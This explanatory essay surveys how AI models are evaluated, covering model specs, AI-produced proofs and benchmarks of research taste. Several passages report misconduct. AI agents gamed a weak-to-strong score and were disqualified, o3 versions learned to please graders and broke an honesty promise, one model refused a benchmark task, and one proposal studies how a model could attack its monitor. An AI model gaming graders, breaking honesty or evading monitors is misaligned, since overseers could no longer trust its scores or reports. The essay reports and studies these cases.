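An evaluator that ranks pitches well can still grade them poorly if it draws the boundaries between grades in the wrong places. Asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, three leading models were right 74 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on this task before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it. Much of the fine-tuned models' large lead in grading may therefore come from learning where the boundaries are. A developer who only needs to know which of two ideas is better would gain less from fine-tuning.

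### Principles that leave room for judgement

Developers also write general principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions.

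OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions, so they need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers to develop good judgement rather than impose strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation and training on a rigid rule may have bad effects elsewhere. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where predictability matters most. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's approach also aims to make the values that shape its models more transparent.

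Written principles must be applied to specific answers before they can provide a training signal. In Anthropic's original method, from 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. It then used the principles to choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and a reward model learned from those choices. The model's interpretation of the principles thus replaced some of the human choices. If the model consistently misreads a principle, training will reinforce the error.

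Examples can help settle how a specification should be read, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples teach little, just as a test on an ordinary day would not have revealed the two readings of "controlled variables" at Leveson's reactor.

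It is also harder to check whether a model follows a principle than whether it follows a rule. A program can count the bullet points in an answer, but deciding whether the answer shows "care" requires another judge. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

### Serving the goal or pleasing the grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that has learned to do what they want will get high scores, and so will a model that has learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Developers cannot tell the two apart by their scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

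They start with two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when users prefer it

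A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe the grader and users as wanting different things, because a document about the grader alone could lead the model to infer that users want the same thing. For their main results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds so that they can still detect an effect on a style the model nearly always uses. When they tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, it correctly identified whose wishes each model followed.

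They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on which behaviour the documents described as earning reward.

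These versions of o3 were never released, and the tests mainly covered programming. The invented documents might also have favoured one side in a way the researchers missed. But Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, whose monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

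A trait can spread during training even if no criterion mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where w is an answer's reward and z is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't:

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w

Suppose a model writes two flattering answers, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and two plain ones, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, flattery rises from 50% of answers to about 58%. The increase is the covariance between flattery and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.6). It is the same whether the flattery caused the higher rewards or merely appeared in answers that were better for other reasons.

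A trait that earns reward on many kinds of task has more chances to be reinforced, so Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on reward-seeking. If training is divided equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of it. Developers often add more kinds of task to stop a model from relying on a narrow shortcut, but doing so could strengthen reward-seeking.

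## AI research where success has a score

Mathematicians can get a definite verdict on a finished proof from a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, while Lean requires all of them. Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into this form, and proved 30,300 theorems along the way.

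Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show that a wrong proof is nearly right. But a long proof consists of many smaller statements, and a model can have Lean check each one separately. In effect, this replaces one enormous search with thousands of smaller ones. The model still has to decide which statements to try.

### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) calls them look-alikes. Both use the products formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no column used twice. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. VP ≠ VNP means that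 the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, unlike the number needed for the determinant.

For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. The difference in difficulty appears only as tables get larger.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof fills 70 pages and that its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's proof, which followed about four hours later, also has a formal version. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The report quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. The more famous question of P versus NP, whether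 every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open. Varun Kanade of Oxford expects it to need new methods.

A day later OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. An exponent of 9/4 means that, for very large tables, the best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations.

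With the method taught in schools, doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, recounts how Volker Strassen cut this factor to 7 in 1969 by multiplying two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.81. Later researchers lowered the exponent to just above 2.37, a factor of about 5.2, and an exponent of 9/4 gives a factor of about 4.8. Many had hoped for an exponent of 2, which would make multiplying two tables almost as fast as writing them down. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that an exponent of 9/4 is incompatible with that hope. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other researchers within weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication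 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers the value 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of that proof, which two different checking programs accepted. The rebuild was partly meant to find hidden assumptions. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but a person has to confirm that those definitions match the ones mathematicians use. The gap between requirement and specification appears here too, but it is far narrower because mathematicians agree on the definitions.

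A verifier also does not measure how interesting a result is. On the way to 9/4, OpenAI's model proved a new limit on how quickly circuits can decide whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier limits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and this one grows faster. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed that this settled a question from the 1970s until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. OpenAI's Lean code did not extend the limit to ordinary circuits, and Go Check Yourself later provided a Lean proof of that step.

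In October, OpenAI had also released machine-generated work on two subjects in mathematical analysis, the Kakeya problem and local smoothing. Maier notes that this work too came with partial machine-checked proofs.

Mathematicians had singled out VP ≠ VNP and the matrix exponent as important decades earlier, so the proofs show what AI can do with a good question and a reliable test of the answer, but not how well it would choose the questions. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had objected that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding.

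### Raising a score in AI research

Some experiments on AI systems produce a score that is nearly as definite as a proof. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. This task is like the payroll task in everything but subject. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

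Those figures don't measure what the person could achieve with another week, so they don't show that the model is 13 times better. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so the result is no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

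A second project gave the agents more freedom. It concerned *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model merely copies its teacher, it will perform no better than the teacher does. Researchers therefore measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

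gap recovered = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% with perfect teaching. If the strong model gets 70% with this teacher, it has recovered half of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. They proposed and ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their methods to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, they had recovered 97%.

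The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas. But prescribing a detailed workflow badly hurt their progress.

The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks that the agents had not worked on, and 47% on coding tasks. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had probably exploited peculiarities of the two small models they were given. A single trial of one method is weak evidence about the others, but this trial comes closest to the project's real purpose.

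Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. On a task about predicting whether code worked, another ran the code. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That seems plausible when a server can pick out the successes. Without a reliable score, people would have more results to judge as the number of experiments grew. People also chose the problem and the scoring rule, and Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation.

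### How TasteVal measures research taste

Neither project separates good ideas from fast, skilful programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark designed to do so. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar distinction between "strategic" taste, which is for choosing a problem, and "tactical" taste, which is for choosing how to approach it.

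In each run, a *Researcher*, which may be a model or a person, describes an experiment in words but may not write or see any code. The *Coder*, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports what happened without offering conclusions or advice. It isn't told whether the Researcher is human. A third model, the monitor, rejects any description that dictates programming details or leaves the Coder to make research decisions.

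Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions cannot leak into training data, but they published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens, or word fragments, from a pool of about 5 billion to train a small language model. The pool is unfiltered web text in nine languages, with over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and it includes plenty of spam and cookie notices. The score is how well the trained model predicts new text, averaged over the languages. The Researcher might begin by giving every language an equal share, then test whether repeating the Zulu pages helps more than it hurts.

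The Researcher has up to 120 hours in total, including 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set whose scores stay hidden, which makes it harder to benefit from lucky errors.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The experts had more than five proposals rejected per run, while Claude Opus 5.5 had about one rejected every two runs. Three-quarters of those rejections were for leaving too much unsaid. The experts may have been used to colleagues who fill in the gaps, and they improved with practice.

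The benchmark defines taste as compute efficiency. A Researcher with good taste wastes fewer experiments and so reaches a given score in fewer hours:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead ends at 0.9 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.9 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A separate *performance multiplier* compares only the final scores, and would be 1.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second.

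Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task throughout barely changed the result. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and multipliers varied enormously between them. The comparison was demanding because it set the model's average run against the best of two or more experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

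### Why speed accelerated and final scores did not

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear change of pace. Jaffe and Sherburn report the two trends without explaining why they differ, but much of the difference probably arises because early experiments in a typical run bring large gains, while later ones take a lot of work for small gains.

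Suppose that an expert's score rises in this way, and that four models finish their 40 hours at different points along the expert's curve:

| Model's final score | Hours the expert needed to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

Between the first two models, the final score and the multiplier both double. Between the last two, the score rises by 11%, but the multiplier quadruples. If final scores improve at a steady rate, the compute multiplier will therefore grow faster as models approach the flat part of the curve.

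The measured results follow this pattern. From GPT-4 to o3, the final score nearly doubled (0.22 to 0.43), while the compute multiplier rose less than threefold (0.03 to 0.08). From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 63% (0.70 to 1.14), while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold (0.28 to 2.30).

The acceleration still matters to someone paying for computing time, because saving 30 hours is valuable even if the final score barely changes. It also remained when the researchers calculated it differently. But it doesn't show that models suddenly began to have much better ideas. The results also don't rule out a modest acceleration in final scores, which would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

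### Taste or metric optimisation

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at raising a score. Everyone receives the problem and the scoring method in advance, so nobody has to decide whether the score is worth raising.

The content of the winning submissions gives the objection some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by comparing them with the published literature. Most either followed an existing recipe or combined known components, and a few changed a component substantially. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts invented nothing new either; 72% of their submissions combined known components and 20% followed existing recipes. The tasks evidently reward careful adaptation, and they can't show whether experts would beat models at work that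 needs a new idea.

The objection is too strong if it means that such work involves no taste. The Researcher has no formula for deciding whether to filter the German pages or repeat the Zulu ones, and sees the score only after the experiment has used part of the budget. Choosing well before then takes the kind of judgement that Kahneman and Klein studied, and the feedback on it is fast and accurate.

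The experts still had an advantage in deciding which results to trust. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results of the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming no change and the lowest error that random variation allows. Assuming no change gives an error of 0.61, and the best models' error had fallen slowly since 2024, by about 0.05 a year.

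Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, whereas researchers at the leading companies often have to build their own measure of progress. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method and all scores from the Researcher on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against experts without scores.

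Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Models therefore seem able to get better at building good proxies, although here the proxies could still be checked against the hidden score afterwards.

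The limits of the benchmark matter most when forecasters use its results. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which improving taste alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models are improving as quickly at choosing problems as at solving them.

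## AI research where success has no agreed score

*Research taste* is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic also includes knowing when to give up on a line of work, and counts research taste among the things people still do better than AI.

These decisions are separate, and someone could be good at one and bad at the others. A chemist with money for one project has to choose among three. Halfway through, a sample that should be inert reacts, and the chemist has to decide whether it is contaminated or has revealed something new. After six months without progress, the chemist has to decide whether to continue.

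Jaffe and Sherburn could measure part of this because their benchmark fixes the problem and returns a score within minutes. Most research offers no such score, so tests of a model's taste need a substitute. Researchers have used experts' opinions, a field's later work, project outcomes, and an employer's standards.

### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of people who work on AI safety in place of an agreed score. Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. One proposal was to study whether a model working inside a monitoring system could learn things that would help it attack the system, such as how long the monitor takes to respond. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring those for each question. They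 then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The original scores showed almost no agreement. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only part of the data:

1. They kept scores that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after discussion. On pairs of proposals that answered the same question, agreement rose to 68%.
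2. They required the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points. Agreement rose to 83% on pairs that answered the same question, though only 18 such pairs remained, and from 64% to 79% on pairs that answered different ones.
3. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. Without this limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs.

The finished test has 92 pairs, and the researchers estimate that another expert would agree with its answers 77% of the time.

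This filtering makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than the real task. The 77% applies only to pairs where a researcher was sure and saw a large difference. A funder with ten respectable proposals and money for two faces mostly close calls, which the test leaves out. Each answer also comes from a single researcher, and one of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 answers. A model could lose marks for disagreeing with one researcher when most other experts would have agreed with the model.

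Of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The lowest score was 41%, and guessing would give 50%. There were so few pairs that if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored about 60% too. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests its result was not only luck, but most of the other models did not improve in this way.

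The size of the gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them Baig and colleagues put human agreement at about 70% and Fable 5 at 62%. On pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it was shown the questions, against 76% for people. On pairs that answered the same question, it scored only 31%. The instructions told people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still dwelt on this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

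The researchers also had those five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical or more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their judgements of importance, which had little to do with the researchers' preferences. Their judgements of novelty matched those preferences considerably better but had almost no influence on their overall choices. Dawes thought that people know what to look for but combine it badly, and these models seem to have a similar problem.

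The recorded discussions help to explain why the experts disagreed. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would still work in new settings. In another 21%, they weighted importance, practicality and novelty differently, as Kuhn's astronomers could with accuracy and simplicity. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it cannot show which weights are right. Averaging two partners' original scores left their agreement with outsiders at 57%, while discussion raised it to 68%, so discussion did more than average out errors.

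### Good designs for less interesting questions

Experts may agree about some parts of a proposal and not others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested this by asking 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI models graded each proposal against a condensed version of a well-known paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which proposal would teach them more about something important.

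Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although these may differ in many other ways. Almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. They looked for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or geography exposes similar people to different conditions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the comparison is partly between current and older methods.

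The models' questions did much worse, but the human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. Hall and Myers consider whether the models lack a sense of what matters or whether there is no shared standard for them to learn. They also suggest that people may value a question because a person asked it, but that is hard to reconcile with a blind comparison unless the graders could recognise the AI proposals. It seems more likely that the graders shared a weak preference. As with journal reviewers, two graders may rarely agree about a particular pair even though their combined verdicts favour Snyder.

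### Comparing proposals with the published record

Published research and its reviews provide far more data than ten experts can. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It kept papers whose reviewers had agreed closely about *soundness*, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions, and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results, which produced 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals, 1,099 in total.

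Twelve models judged whether each proposal was sound. Under ordinary instructions, they approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

The stricter instructions made the models reject more proposals but did not, on average, make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected was 59% under the ordinary instructions and 58% under the strict ones, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4, one of the better judges under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69% on this measure. A laboratory that used most of these models to screen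 ideas could adjust the instructions to approve fewer unsound proposals or to reject fewer sound ones, but it would still make many mistakes.

Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels. The conference's reviewers saw complete papers, so they may have marked down reasonable plans for poor execution. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

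In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether models would choose the research that people went on to do. They gathered papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation, and had six models write proposals after searching only those papers. They compared over 90,000 proposals with the papers published in the same areas in 2026.

One comparison concerns reading. For each pair of documents, the researchers calculate

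overlap = number of sources both cite / number of sources either cites

If a proposal cites 20 papers, a 2026 paper cites 30, and both cite 10 of the same papers, the overlap is 10 out of 40 distinct papers, or 0.25. The other comparison is of ideas. A model summarises each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and a judge model identifies which of these match. Rarer kinds of match count for more, so a shared plan has more weight than a shared problem.

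Human papers also overlap little with each other, so Zhong and colleagues use the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the models reached 26% of this level for sources and 18% for ideas. They came closer to people on what to study than on how to study it. For example, one 2026 paper looked at how models can adapt to a changing environment without losing old abilities. Its method kept the original network unchanged and trained a small addition to it. An AI proposal for the same problem stored past observations to look up later, without any training. The gap narrowed only a little when the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

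### Taste or conformity?

A low match with later research could mean that a model has poor taste, or that it has proposed something the field missed. A model could also match many papers by proposing what everyone was already going to do. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. The table compares these ratings with each model's idea match in one area, machine-learning systems, when the models had access to one another's earlier proposals.

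| Source of the ideas | Match with 2026 ideas | Reviewers' overall rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.0% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.5% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.3% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.9% | 46.9 |
| Human papers | 13.6% | 49.5 |

Models whose proposals matched human ideas more often tended to get lower ratings from reviewers. Llama 4 Scout had the most matches and the lowest rating. Its proposals may have matched more often because they were vaguer and so overlapped with more papers. A developer who chose among the six models by how often they matched human ideas would still have picked the one reviewers liked least. The ratings are based on only 16 proposals per model, but the difference between the highest and lowest is large.

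Zhong and colleagues defend matching by comparing individual proposals. Reviewers rated expected success at an average of 47 out of 100 for proposals with no human counterpart and 54 for those with one. The researchers conclude that unmatched ideas are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be true on average, but the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same (37.9 and 39.2). The reviewers also belong to the field whose choices set the standard, so they might expect unfamiliar approaches to fail. And an average is a poor guide to the rare idea that turns out to be right, which a laboratory would most want to find.

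The comparison also favours published papers because their authors had usually found that the approach worked before describing it. None of the six models was among the strongest available in November 2026, so the results are a poor guide to the best current systems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) uses a different method and reaches the compatible conclusion that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but from a narrower range than people do.

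Forecasts of scientific progress show the same weakness. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 advances in eight sciences. When given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 identified the one that later succeeded in 79% of cases. It predicted whether an advance would happen by a certain date with only 49% accuracy, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". When it had to devise an approach itself, its plans scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real one, although graders found them fairly feasible. A feasible plan that nobody followed is not necessarily bad, so the failure on dates and outcomes is stronger evidence of weakness.

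Counting citations instead does not avoid the problem. *TastyBench* found that leading models of 2025 were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but it also suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of a good project.

### Judging with hindsight

Anthropic used hindsight to test models on 129 moments from its own researchers' work between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

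Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor decision. This favoured Mythos Preview, so the 64% does not mean that it has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the test again on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of those comparisons.

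The two results can be combined if the 20% also applies to Mythos Preview. If a share p of all decisions were detours, the model would win

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of the comparisons overall. For this to reach one half, about 68% of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. If detours made up a quarter of their decisions, the model would win 31% of the time. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, provided somebody can tell when to listen to it.

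Hindsight is also a limited standard. The judge had information about where the researcher's path led, but nobody followed the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The judge and the models it assessed were also all versions of Claude. The control result suggests that the judge did not simply favour Claude, but it may still have favoured suggestions that sounded sensible.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research considerably even if it never acquires good taste, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set the direction and delegate the rest. The company has also found that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Choosing among them becomes more important as they get easier to carry out.

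### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether it would accept a model's work if an employee had produced it. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. On every one of these tasks, Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision, and somebody would have had to find each mistake, so the figure does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. The models may also have met the easier standards and missed the ones that mattered most. They could suggest promising research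 directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run.

Researchers need to know which results to trust, and GPT-6 Astra got this wrong in a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it reported these blanks as a major finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher who saw so many blanks would probably have checked the settings.

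In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes the other faults harder to correct because a model that cannot tell that its draft is worse has no basis for revising it.

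Epoch's standard has the advantage that its staff would have had to use the work. But Epoch is one small organisation with a house style, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. AI work does meet Epoch's standard on some tasks. Fable 5.1 usually got basic chart-making right the first time, so Epoch dropped it from the October test and now partly automates that step.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

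Carrying out research ideas is a more demanding test than asking experts to rate them. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than those from experts. Many people took this as a sign that models would soon lead research.

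In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, erasing the AI ideas' early lead. A reviewer can tell from a page of text that an idea is unusual, but not whether the data it needs exist or whether a simpler method works just as well.

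The models in those studies are now old, but the pattern has not entirely disappeared. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers placed AI proposals only 4 points below human papers for presentation, but 20 points below for expected success. The ratings for expected success are predictions, though, and nobody has yet repeated the full experiment with current models at the same scale.

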